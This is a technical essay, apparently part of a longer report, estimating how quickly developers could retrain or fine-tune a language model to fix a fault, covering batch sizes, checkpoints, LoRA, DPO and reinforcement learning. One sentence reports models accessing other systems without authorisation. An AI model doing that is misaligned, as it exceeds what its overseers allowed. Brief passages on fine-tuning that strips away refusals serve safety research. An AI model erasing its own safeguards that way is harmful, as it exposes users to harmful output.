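How long such a rerun takes depends on how large a batch pretraining can use. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) measured this by training language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights on web text, with batches from about 33,000 to 8.4 million tokens, and counting the steps each run needed to reach a target loss.

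One definition of the critical batch size is the largest batch that needs at most 20% more data than a small, efficient batch. Suppose a run with the small batch takes 100,000 steps. With a batch four times as large, it would ideally take 25,000. If it takes 30,000 instead, it uses 20% more data, which is the most this definition allows.

Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of model size and data by varying one while holding the other constant. Doubling the amount of data increased the critical batch size by almost 40%, while doubling the number of weights increased it by only about 6%. They explain the small effect of model size by arguing that once a network is wide enough, making it wider hardly changes the course of its training, so the critical batch size stays about the same. For the effect of data, they prove that the critical batch size also grows with the number of examples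 in linear regression, a much simpler setting, as long as noise is the main source of error.

If the critical batch size grows with the 0.47th power of the amount of training data, the number of steps at that batch size grows with the 0.53rd power. Training on ten times as much text then takes about 3.4 times as many steps, and about 3.4 times as long if the developer has enough chips to process each larger batch in the same time.

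In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found nearly the same growth using a different method. They trained hundreds of models, the largest with 3.3 billion weights, and for each batch size fitted a curve of loss against the amount of data. They used these curves to estimate how much data each batch size needs to reach a given loss, without training every model to exactly that point. The critical batch size grew with the 0.46th power of the data, or closer to the square root when they included all their runs. The two teams used different text, network designs and learning-rate schedules, which makes the agreement more convincing. Bergsma and colleagues also showed that models of different sizes had different critical batch sizes at the same loss, because they had needed different amounts of data to reach it. Earlier work had assumed that the critical batch size depended only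 on the loss.

In the same experiments, Bergsma and colleagues found that the best weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, rises in proportion to the batch size until the batch passes the critical size. At six of the eight batch sizes they tried, adjusting weight decay worked better than adjusting the learning rate. A developer moving to a larger batch could therefore calculate this setting in advance instead of searching for it.

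### Measuring the limit during a run

Both of these teams measured a single limit for a whole run. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the limit changes during training. They took checkpoints from two earlier Olmo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. From each checkpoint they started several copies with different batch sizes, scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, and trained each copy on another 2 billion tokens. The critical batch size at each checkpoint was the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses for smaller batches.

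The limit was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The curves for the two models were similar, which again suggests that model size has little effect on the limit. A developer could therefore measure it on a small model before starting a large run.

The gradient noise scale was a poor substitute for these measurements. Merrill and colleagues calculated it for the same models and found values several orders of magnitude too low. For the larger model, it also didn't follow the same trend. They note that it assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature, which may not hold for language models trained with Adam. A developer who relied on the noise scale could choose a batch size far too small and wait much longer than necessary for training to finish.

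The branching method also has weaknesses. It assumes that a run which catches up within 2 billion tokens will keep pace afterwards. A batch of 17 million tokens gets only about 120 steps in that window, so a larger batch that needed longer to recover would fail the test, and Merrill and colleagues accept that a longer window might give higher values. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) adds that the method assumes the square-root rule for the learning rate. The method can show how large a batch is efficient under that rule, but not whether the rule gives the best learning rate.

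Because the limit starts low and rises, Merrill and colleagues tried increasing the batch size during the run, which they call batch size warm-up. They trained the 1-billion-weight model on 608 billion tokens, then on another 50 billion while lowering the learning rate to zero. The batch began at 1,024 documents, doubled after 168 billion tokens and doubled again after 503 billion. They compared this with two runs with fixed batches, one of 1,024 documents and one of 4,096.

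| Batch size (documents) | Training steps | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | about 157,000 | 2.5486 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | about 89,000 | 2.5433 |
| 4,096 throughout | about 39,000 | 2.5506 |

The warm-up run used 43% fewer steps than the small-batch run and ended with a slightly lower loss. In *Revisiting critical batch size for large-batch OLMo pretraining* (June 2025), the Allen Institute for AI said it planned to use the method in later models.

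For an urgent repair, the run with large batches throughout may be more relevant. It took 75% fewer steps than the small-batch run, and its final loss was only 0.002 higher. Its loss on correct answers to exam-style questions was somewhat worse, and the small-batch run did best of the three on that measure. These are single runs of a small model, and differences this small could be partly luck. Still, a developer who needs a replacement quickly might well accept differences of this size.

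### Why the published limits differ

These studies agree that the useful batch size depends mainly on the amount of data and hardly on model size. Their absolute numbers are harder to compare because they define the critical batch size differently. Bergsma and colleagues use the older definition from McCandlish and colleagues, in which a run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum data. Zhang and colleagues allow only 20% more than the minimum, so their limit is several times lower for the same training run.

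Their largest model shows how much this matters. For 1.2 billion weights and about 25 billion tokens, Zhang and colleagues fitted the number of steps as

S = 3,897 + 43.4 million / B

where B is the batch size in sequences of 512 tokens. By their own definition, the critical batch size is about 2,530 sequences, or 1.3 million tokens, and the run takes 21,000 steps. By the older definition it is 43.4 million divided by 3,897, or about 11,100 sequences. That is 5.7 million tokens, and the run takes 7,800 steps. The larger batch makes the run 2.7 times shorter and uses about 63% more text.

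Some papers use a different quantity, the optimal batch size. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes it from the critical size, defining the optimal batch as the one that gives the best final model for a fixed amount of data, regardless of how long training takes. Bergsma and colleagues found that very small batches gave slightly worse models, although in theory the smallest batch should always give the best one. They found that the optimal size also grows with the amount of data. For a 610-million-weight model, the best batch was 252 sequences, with a loss of 2.563. The loss rose to 2.637 at 2,016 sequences and 2.891 at 8,064. Treating the optimal batch size as an upper limit leads to an overestimate of how long training has to take.

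The critical batch size can also differ depending on whether it is defined strictly, by training steps, or more loosely, by loss. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens on a budget of 10.4 billion tokens. The best loss at 2 million tokens was within 0.004 of the others, so by that paper's definition even the largest batch was below the critical size. The formula of Zhang and colleagues puts the limit for this amount of data at about 0.9 million tokens. The training methods differed, which may explain part of the gap. But late in training, even a small difference in loss can correspond to many steps. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, most runs of the 1.2-billion-weight model reached a loss of 2.8 by step 30,000, yet the best run reached the target of 2.736 more than 5,000 steps before the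 next one.

The most important disagreement for frontier models is whether the limit keeps rising after the first few hundred billion tokens. In the formula of Zhang and colleagues, it keeps rising with the amount of data, whereas the limit that Merrill and colleagues measured levels off. Part of the difference arises because Zhang and colleagues measure an average over the run, which keeps growing for a while after the limit at each moment has stopped. But if the limit at each moment stays at 17 million tokens, the average can never exceed that either. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their curve fits the growth the other studies found. Nobody has published measurements that settle this for the amounts of text used in frontier pretraining.

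### An estimate for 15 trillion tokens

The formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted for their 302-million-weight model is

B* = 22.91 × D^0.47

They label D as billions of tokens, but their table of forecasts matches the formula only if D is in millions of tokens and B* is in sequences of 512 tokens. For 30 billion tokens, for example, they forecast a batch of 2,833 sequences, or about 1.5 million tokens. With these units, the formula gives 28 million tokens per batch for a pretraining run on 15 trillion tokens, or about 540,000 steps. Bergsma and colleagues quote the same formula with both D and B* in tokens, which gives 36 million tokens per batch and 420,000 steps.

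The table below shows how long 15 trillion tokens would take under these and other assumptions. The middle column uses 5.6 seconds per step, the average for the 32-billion-weight Olmo model.

| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | 1 second per step | 5.6 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 million, formula read in plain tokens | 420,000 | 5 days | 27 days | 49 days |
| 28 million, formula read in sequences | 540,000 | 6 days | 35 days | 63 days |
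| 17 million, if the limit stays level | 890,000 | 10 days | 58 days | 103 days |
| 8 million, as for the Olmo model | 1.9 million | 22 days | 122 days | 217 days |

A run with a batch of 28 million tokens would finish with a slightly higher loss than one with small batches. Matching the small-batch result takes 20% more steps by definition, which adds about a day at one second per step and nearly two weeks at ten seconds per step.

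This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind the formula, which used at most about 25 billion tokens; 15 trillion is 600 times as much. Zhang and colleagues also published versions of the formula for overheads of 10% and 50%. At 15 trillion tokens, these give batches of 29 million and 22 million tokens respectively. They can't both be right, because a developer who tolerates more overhead can use a larger batch. The estimate is probably good enough to distinguish weeks from years, but not five weeks from nine.

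The time per step depends on the size of the model and the cluster. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations for one step on 28 million tokens. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed, completing a step in ten seconds takes about 4,200 chips, and completing it in one second takes about 42,000. Only developers who can take a very large cluster away from other work can therefore achieve the shorter times in the table.

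A developer with even more chips could go beyond the 20% overhead. If the equations from smaller runs still hold, the critical batch size by the older definition would be about five times larger, or 140 million tokens. At that batch size, the run would take around 215,000 steps, or two and a half days at one second per step. It would process twice the minimum amount of text and need five times as many chips to keep each step at one second. With an unlimited batch size, the minimum would be about 107,000 steps, or 30 hours.

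Actual runs are much slower than these minimums. Companies rarely publish how long pretraining takes for their largest models, so the best documented comparison is again the 32-billion-weight Olmo model. At the pace of its 44.5-day run, 15 trillion tokens would take about four months. For the Olmo run, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 17 million tokens, the same as Merrill and colleagues measured on its smaller predecessors. The team used batches of 8 million tokens. With twice the chips and twice the batch size, it could perhaps have finished in a little over three weeks.

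Another way to save time is to train a smaller replacement on more text. Each step is then faster, and the extra text allows a larger batch. Bergsma and colleagues found that with large batches, a 266-million-weight model trained on 80 tokens per weight needed less time and compute than a 610-million-weight model trained on 20 tokens per weight. This assumes that the developer uses extra chips only to split the batch. If chips could also split the model perfectly, so that a larger model took no longer per step, a larger model trained on less text would finish sooner.

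### Restarting from a late checkpoint

Developers save checkpoints throughout pretraining, so a rerun can start partway through. Returning to a checkpoint 90% of the way through leaves a tenth of the tokens to repeat, or 1.5 trillion for a run on 15 trillion. The critical batch size is already near its highest level by then, so the developer can use large batches from the start of the rerun. At 17 million tokens per batch, the remaining tokens take about 90,000 steps, or roughly a day at one second per step and ten days at ten seconds.

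An earlier checkpoint may be a better starting point than the latest one. The learning rate usually falls steadily towards the end of pretraining, on a schedule fixed in advance. At a very low learning rate, the model changes little in response to new text, and raising the rate again can disturb what it has already learned. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the weights. This worked as well as a common falling schedule and let them continue from a checkpoint for as long as they liked. A developer who expects to need repairs could pretrain this way, or at least keep checkpoints from before the learning rate falls.

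How much a late restart can fix depends on when the model learned the unwanted behaviour. If the harmful text was spread evenly through the data, a model restarted from a checkpoint 90% of the way through pretraining has already seen 90% of that text. Filtering the rest would leave most of the knowledge in the model, where an attacker could probably recover it by fine-tuning. If the problem came from documents the developer added near the end, restarting from a checkpoint saved just before then would work as well as starting over. Saving the riskiest subjects for the last part of pretraining would therefore make sense, because a developer could later remove them without repeating the rest, though nobody seems to have tested this on a frontier model.

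Good examples added late make up a larger share of the remaining training data, which may strengthen their influence but could also make the model worse at other things. The developer also has to guess how many examples are enough, but can try several amounts at once by training separate versions from the same checkpoint, as in the branching experiments.

### Repeating the later stages

Repeating pretraining produces a new base model, even when it starts from a late checkpoint, so every later stage has to run again. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo model, mid-training, fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning together took at least ten days. Pretraining took 44.5 days, so a complete rerun at the original speed would take about 55 days. Restarting from a checkpoint 90% of the way through pretraining would take about 15 days, two thirds of them for the later stages.

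The faster pretraining gets, the larger the share of the total time these stages take. A developer who finished pretraining in a week would probably spend longer on the later stages, most of which run at smaller scale and gain less from a large cluster. The developer can save some time by reusing the example answers, training tasks and scoring programs, but the old model's test results don't carry over. The new model may refuse different requests or show faults the old one never had, so the developer has to repeat the full safety evaluation, and any fault it finds may need another round of post-training.

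## How quickly can supervised fine-tuning deliver a fix?

When the fault is in a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge, a developer can often fine-tune the existing model on examples of better behaviour without repeating pretraining. This can take minutes. Suppose the developer trains once on each of 5,000 example answers, and each training step takes five seconds. With 16 examples per batch, the run has 313 steps and takes 26 minutes. Increasing the batch size to 64 reduces the run to 79 steps and less than seven minutes, provided the developer uses four times as many chips to keep each step at five seconds.

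Larger batches stop saving time soon after that, because the developer runs out of examples long before running out of chips. At 512 examples per batch, a set of 5,000 gives only ten steps, and putting all 5,000 in one batch gives a single step. One step moves the weights once, in the direction that looked best from the starting point, which is rarely enough to learn a new behaviour.

Full fine-tuning stages are larger. The Olmo team's took 36 hours, but it trained a base model to follow instructions and reason at length, which a model being repaired can already do.

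### How a fixed data set limits the batch

In pretraining, a developer can pay for a larger batch by processing more text. In the equations of McCandlish and colleagues, a run with batch size B needs E_min (1 + B/B_crit) examples to reach its target. A developer who has only E examples and uses each of them once can therefore reach the target with a batch no larger than

B = B_crit (E/E_min − 1)

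In a hypothetical case, E_min is 4,000 examples and B_crit is 64. With 5,000 examples, the largest batch that works is 16, which gives the 313 steps above. With 10,000 examples, the largest batch is 96 and the run takes 105 steps. Doubling the data cuts the training time by two thirds but requires six times as many chips during the run. Since a cluster can generate and check examples in parallel, extra chips may save more time if they are used to make more data before the run than if they are only used to train on the original data set. Nobody seems to have fitted these equations to safety fine-tuning, so the numbers only illustrate the relationship.

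### Measurements on four business tasks

The largest recent set of measurements comes from Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned nine open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on data from four customers. They planned 1,008 runs, each with one pass over 5,000 examples, at batch sizes from 8 to 64. The model improved on its starting point in 970 runs, and the other 38 all used the highest learning rate.

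None of the tasks was a safety fix. The data were also unusually consistent, because a model had revised every example answer until it passed the customer's evaluation. Fine-tuning on safety data that graders disagree about could give different results.

Smaller batches reached a lower loss, as expected given that they allow more steps from the same data. They also took hardly any longer. On one machine with eight H200 chips, the time for a full pass varied by only about 10% across all batch sizes. A batch of 64 needs an eighth as many steps as a batch of 8, but each step requires eight times as much work from the same chips. A developer with a fixed machine therefore saves almost no time by using a larger batch. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test increasing the number of chips along with the batch size, which is the case that matters in an emergency.

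In their timings, starting the software and evaluating the model at the end added about 30% to the training time. These steps also limit how short a run can be, because they can easily take longer than the training if a developer cuts it to a few minutes.

### LoRA adapters and large batches

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with

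W′ = W + γBA

where A and B are two thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 64, meaning that A has 64 rows and B has 64 columns, the two new matrices contain about 524,000 together, or 3% as many.

LoRA trains fewer weights, which saves a lot of memory but not necessarily much time. Thinking Machines Lab calculates in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, because the computer still has to run every example forwards and backwards through the original weights. O'Neill and colleagues measured almost the same time per step for both methods. The memory saving matters more to a developer who wants to test many possible fixes at once, because each test can run on fewer chips.

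LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, though full fine-tuning did at least as well in all 72 direct comparisons. A learning rate of 0.001 was close to the best for LoRA at every model size, and it worked without further tuning on two much larger models, one with 235 billion weights. If that rate also works for safety data, a developer can skip a round of trial runs.

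LoRA may work less well with large batches, however. Thinking Machines Lab trained models on 10,000 reasoning examples and found that LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch grew. At a batch size of 32 the gap was small and shrank during training, but at large batch sizes it persisted. Raising the rank didn't help, so a lack of trainable weights can't be the reason. The company suspects that LoRA's product of two matrices is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so the company thinks the gap may not matter much in practice, but the gap would matter to someone using large batches to save time.

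Two papers from February 2026 qualify the advice to keep batches small. In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 100,000 mathematics examples and searched for the best learning rate at each batch size. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size rose with the amount of data but hardly changed with rank or model size, so a developer could search for it on a small model, as long as the search uses the full data set.

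Lee and Lee also ran a version in which every batch size got 200 steps. Larger batches then did better, up to a point, because the model saw more examples. So part of the damage from large batches in ordinary fine-tuning comes from taking too few steps.

The other paper, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, shows how easily a badly chosen learning rate can look like a batch size limit. For a model with 1 billion weights trained on 100,000 mathematics examples, LoRA's accuracy was:

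| Batch size | Steps per pass | Learning rate 0.0002 | 0.00063 | 0.0011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6,250 | 20.0% | 18.0% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 1,563 | 17.5% | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| 128 | 782 | 15.9% | 19.6% | 20.3% |

Raising the batch size from 16 to 128 while keeping the learning rate at 0.0002 would lower accuracy by four percentage points. With the right learning rate, the larger batch matched the smaller one's accuracy in an eighth as many steps. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy declined at batch sizes of 256 and above, even with the best learning rate.

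Both papers tested only LoRA and its variants, so their results don't show whether full fine-tuning tolerates larger batches. Full fine-tuning took the same number of steps as LoRA at each batch size, so too few steps can't fully explain the gap that Thinking Machines Lab found, though LoRA might need more steps. LoRA's matrix B starts at zero, so changes to matrix A have almost no effect at first, and learning speeds up only as B grows. Thinking Machines Lab has some anecdotal evidence that runs of under about 100 steps need a higher learning rate for this reason. With 5,000 examples, a batch size of 64 already puts a run in that range.

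For an urgent repair with LoRA, a moderate batch size and a retuned learning rate look like the safest choice. A batch size of 128 worked with 100,000 examples, which gave 782 training steps. With 5,000 examples it would give only 40, and nothing in these experiments suggests that 40 steps would work as well.

### What repeated passes cost

A developer can get more training steps from a small data set by training on it several times. In the Baseten experiments, the loss on held-out examples was lowest after about two passes and then rose, but scores on the customers' own evaluations stayed level or improved up to eight passes.

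The model's general ability to follow instructions often declined. O'Neill and colleagues measured this with IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. Scores fell with additional passes in about half the cases. In one of the worst, a model with 8 billion weights scored 0.78 before any fine-tuning, 0.73 after two passes and 0.34 after eight. LoRA did not prevent the decline. Training on one customer's task also lowered the scores on the other three, by between 0.05 and 0.44.

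Training on new examples worked better than repeating old ones. When O'Neill and colleagues replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with the same amount of training on 10,000 different ones, the loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. This is another reason to use chips to generate examples for a safety fix, even if the training run needs few chips.

The choice of optimiser made some difference too. Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, while Adam scales the update for each weight separately. With full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight model, Muon reached a slightly lower loss than AdamW, a common version of Adam, and did equally well on the customers' tasks. Its IFEval scores were higher on all four data sets, by 0.09 on average. It needed a learning rate about a third of AdamW's, and its results worsened quickly at higher rates, so switching to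 it in an emergency without testing would be risky. All these runs used a batch of 16, so they don't show whether Muon would allow larger batches in fine-tuning.

### Preference tuning

Preference tuning has the same shortage of data, and much less is known about its batch limits. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt x, a better one y₁ and a worse one y₂. For each pair it minimises

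−log σ(β [log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))])

π is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. The bracket measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better answer and away from the worse one. The function σ turns this into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the shift. Because the copy is frozen, a cluster can compute its probabilities for all the pairs in parallel before training starts.

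*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends batches of 32 to 128 pairs because smaller batches, it says, make updates noisy and larger ones bring diminishing returns. It cites general experience with DPO but gives no measurements to support these limits. At these batch sizes, one pass over 10,000 pairs takes between 79 and 313 steps, the same as the fine-tuning run at the start of this section.

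*CompassDPO* (2026) compares batch sizes for safety preference tuning and finds that plain DPO tends to get worse as the batch grows, possibly because a large batch mixes easy pairs with very difficult ones and a few extreme pairs dominate the average. The paper's method limits the influence of such pairs and seems to benefit from larger batches. If so, the limit on useful batch size depends partly on the loss function, and a developer could raise it without new hardware.

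None of this measures the critical batch size, which would require counting the steps needed to reach a fixed target at many batch sizes. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does this for reinforcement learning, but there seems to be no equivalent for preference tuning.

### How few examples can restore refusals

Some safety repairs need far fewer than 5,000 examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The models then complied with up to 85.7% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark. Training on a few safety examples restored the refusals.

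Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) go further in *Safety at One Shot*, claiming that a single safety example fully restored safety in five models without making them less useful. The training needed only a few passes over that example, so training time and batch size are practically irrelevant.

Such small numbers are plausible because the models could still recognize harmful requests. Guo and colleagues translated the model's internal state after each layer into the words it would produce if it stopped there. In the damaged models, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. They also copied internal states between the safe model and the damaged one, and found that the final layers largely determined whether the model refused. Making the damaged model begin its answer with a fixed phrase typical of a refusal cut the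 success rate of attacks by 50% without any training.

These experiments repaired a behaviour that the developer had already taught the model and that later training had disrupted. Teaching a model something new could take much more data, and finding a method that works could take many short training runs, as it did for the AI agents of Chen and colleagues.

It is also uncertain how far a small repair generalises. A few examples can't cover every subject in a benchmark of harmful requests, so the restored refusals must extend to some requests unlike those in training. They probably do so because the model already recognises many kinds of harm and only has to relearn to refuse them. A small repair would not help with harm the model doesn't recognise. A benchmark of single requests also can't show how a model will act halfway through a long computer task, when no one has asked for anything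 harmful and the danger comes from the model's own choices.

### How later training undoes the fix

The same experiments show how fragile such a repair is. If 100 ordinary examples can remove most of a model's refusals, the next routine update may too. The size of the effect varies a lot. In *HyperSafe* (2026), fine-tuned models from two families, with 7 and 8 billion weights, gave harmful responses in 19% to 31% of cases, well below the worst result of Guo and colleagues.

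Removing troublesome examples from the new training data may not prevent fine-tuning from damaging safety. One theory is that a few examples cause the damage because their gradients conflict with those for safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by comparing the examples with the most conflict, those with the least, and a random set. All three damaged safety to a similar degree.

They explain the fragility by the curvature of the loss, which determines how strongly a small change in the weights affects the model's behaviour. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the curvature in one part of the final layer had risen to about 11 times its earlier value for refusals, but by only about 20% for answering science questions. Small further updates could therefore disturb refusals much more than knowledge, and accuracy on the science questions fell by only about 10%. LoRA reduced the early damage,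 as did ASAM, an optimiser that favours regions of low curvature. Both protected the models less with more fine-tuning data.

A developer can instead mix safety examples into all later training. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) examines which examples are most useful for this, and warns that too many of them make a model refuse harmless requests. It's hard to set a limit, because it presumably depends on the model and on how closely the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones. The developer has to test for these refusals separately, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a benchmark of harmful requests, and ordinary tests of mathematics or coding might not reveal the problem either.

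The fix's fragility is also a reason to add it after preference tuning and reinforcement learning, since either could weaken it. But the narrow training could then damage abilities that the earlier stages built, as it did in the Baseten experiments. Training on a small number of varied examples for one or two passes should keep that risk low. If the fault is in how the model acts during long tasks, example answers may not be enough, and the developer may have to repeat reinforcement learning anyway.

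## What limits the speed of reinforcement learning?

A developer can prepare the examples for supervised fine-tuning in advance, but reinforcement learning needs new rollouts (the model's own answers or task attempts) throughout the run, because rollouts from earlier versions of the model gradually go out of date. Most of the run's time is therefore spent waiting for the model to finish its answers or, when it is learning to act on a computer, its tasks.

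### One update from start to finish

*Seer* (Qin, He et al., 2025) describes the usual loop. Chips running the current model generate rollouts for a batch of prompts, and programs or other models score each rollout. The training program turns the scores into learning signals, updates the weights and sends the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the loop repeats.

The learning signal is the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than expected. A common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) estimates the expected reward by having the model try each prompt several times. Suppose two of eight rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure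 has an advantage of −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the successful rollouts and lowers it for every token in the failed ones, in proportion to the advantage. If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from any point in a rollout. This lets PPO assign different advantages to tokens in the same rollout, but training the critic takes extra computation, and an inaccurate critic can push the updates in the wrong direction.

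Qin and colleagues measured how the time divides up on three production workloads at Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models:

| Model | Generating rollouts | Training | Sending out new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K2 | 87% | 10% | 3% |

Making the training part ten times faster would shorten the loop for Kimi K2 by only 9%.

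### Why the slowest rollout holds everything up

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. For every token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic if they are writing only one rollout. Several rollouts can share each reading. For a model with 110 billion weights, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* calculates that writing 32 rollouts at once takes only about 2.3 times as long per token as writing one. More chips let a developer generate more rollouts at the same time, but the tokens within each rollout must still be written in order. Training on a finished rollout doesn't have this limit, because chips can process all its tokens together.

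In synchronous training, every rollout in a batch comes from the newest weights, so the update can't begin until the last rollout is finished. *WAR* (2026) describes how chips that finish short rollouts sit idle until the longest ones are done. The wait can be long because rollouts vary so much in length. Qin and colleagues found outputs ranging from a few hundred to 96,000 tokens, and in one workload a few very long groups of rollouts nearly doubled generation time. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that the chips spent between 46% and 82% of generation time on a single remaining response. *Heddle* (2026) reports that when models carried out tasks with tools, the slowest task took more than four times as long as the median.

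Filtering adds to the delay. Some systems discard groups of rollouts that carry no learning signal and keep generating until they have enough usable groups. *ARC* (2026) points out that a group is usable only once all its rollouts have finished and passed the filter, so one slow rollout also holds back the others for the same prompt.

A larger batch is more likely to contain a very slow rollout. In the data behind the adaptive tensor parallelism paper, batches of 128 responses contained an average of 2.8 extremely long ones. At that rate, a batch of 16 would have about a 30% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 128 would have a 94% chance. With thousands of rollouts, some will almost certainly reach the developer's length limit, which then determines how long each round of generation takes.

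### The minimum time for a run

Suppose the length limit is 64,000 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens per second. The longest rollout takes 1,280 seconds, or about 21 minutes. If a fix needs 500 synchronous updates, each with new rollouts, generation alone takes at least 7.4 days, no matter how many chips the developer has. If each rollout is instead a computer task that takes four hours, the minimum is 83 days.

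In general, the minimum is

number of rounds × (longest rollout + scoring + update + sending out the weights)

where a round means generating one batch of rollouts. The table counts only the longest rollout, again at 50 tokens per second:

| Longest rollout | One round | 15 rounds | 63 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 5 minutes | 80 minutes | 5.6 hours | 1.9 days |
| 64,000 tokens | 21 minutes | 5.3 hours | 22 hours | 7.4 days |
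| Four-hour task | 4 hours | 2.5 days | 10.5 days | 83 days |

The number of rounds affects training time as much as the length of the rollouts does. There can be far fewer rounds than updates, because many developers split each batch of rollouts into parts and make one update with each part. With eight updates per round, 500 updates take 63 rounds, so the run with 64,000-token rollouts could finish in less than a day. However, after the first update in each round, the model trains on rollouts from slightly older weights.

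Many real runs take far longer than this minimum. *TAILROLL* (2026) measured a 52-minute training step that spent 32 minutes generating rollouts of up to about 16,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, the longest rollout would have taken less than six minutes. Each chip was generating many rollouts at once, which slows each one, so more chips could have shortened the step considerably.

Computer tasks are harder to speed up because part of the time is spent running programs, waiting for websites or talking to a simulated user. Faster text generation doesn't speed up a test suite that takes 20 minutes to run.

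A lower length limit shortens every round, but it can also change what the model learns. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), raising the limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to better final results. For a safety fix, a low limit could cut off the part of the task where the fault appears. A developer might avoid this by starting rollouts from a saved point shortly before the model goes wrong, much as Anthropic did when it investigated its models' unauthorised access to other systems. The model would then practise handling the dangerous decision without repeating the hours before it, though it wouldn't learn to avoid getting into that situation.

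### When a larger batch reaches the target sooner

The other way to shorten a run is to use more rollouts per update and make fewer updates. A team at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested this in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* Its rule is that a larger batch reaches the target sooner only if

q₂/q₁ > N₂/N₁

where q is the number of responses the system generates and trains on per hour, N is the number it needs to reach the target, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the smaller and larger batch. If the larger batch raises throughput by 30% but needs 60% more responses, the run takes 1.6/1.3 = 1.23 times as long.

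For the main experiment, the team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The model generated eight responses to each mathematics problem. The team made one update per batch and scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Every run used the same hardware. The target was 77% accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

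| Prompts per batch | Updates | Responses used | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 hours |
| 128 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 hours |
| 256 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 hours |
| 512 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 hours |
| 1,024 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 hours |
| 2,048 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 hours |
| 4,096 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 hours |
| 256, learning rate not raised | 100 | 205,000 | 16.9 hours |

With batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts, the model learned about equally well from each response. A batch of 1,024 reached the target 29% sooner than a batch of 128 because the same chips processed responses faster. At 2,048 prompts, the model learned less from each response and needed 60% more of them. Doubling the batch from 128 to 256 without raising the learning rate took 67% more responses and 42% more time than keeping it at 128.

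The speedup from generating more responses at once varies between systems. In a second experiment, the Tencent team used PPO to train one of the company's Hunyuan models. Four times as many responses took 1.74 times as long to collect, so throughput rose by a factor of 2.29. With Qwen3 and GRPO, generation throughput rose by a factor of at most 1.36. The Hunyuan model learned about equally well per response with batches of 256 to 2,048 responses, but worse at 4,096.

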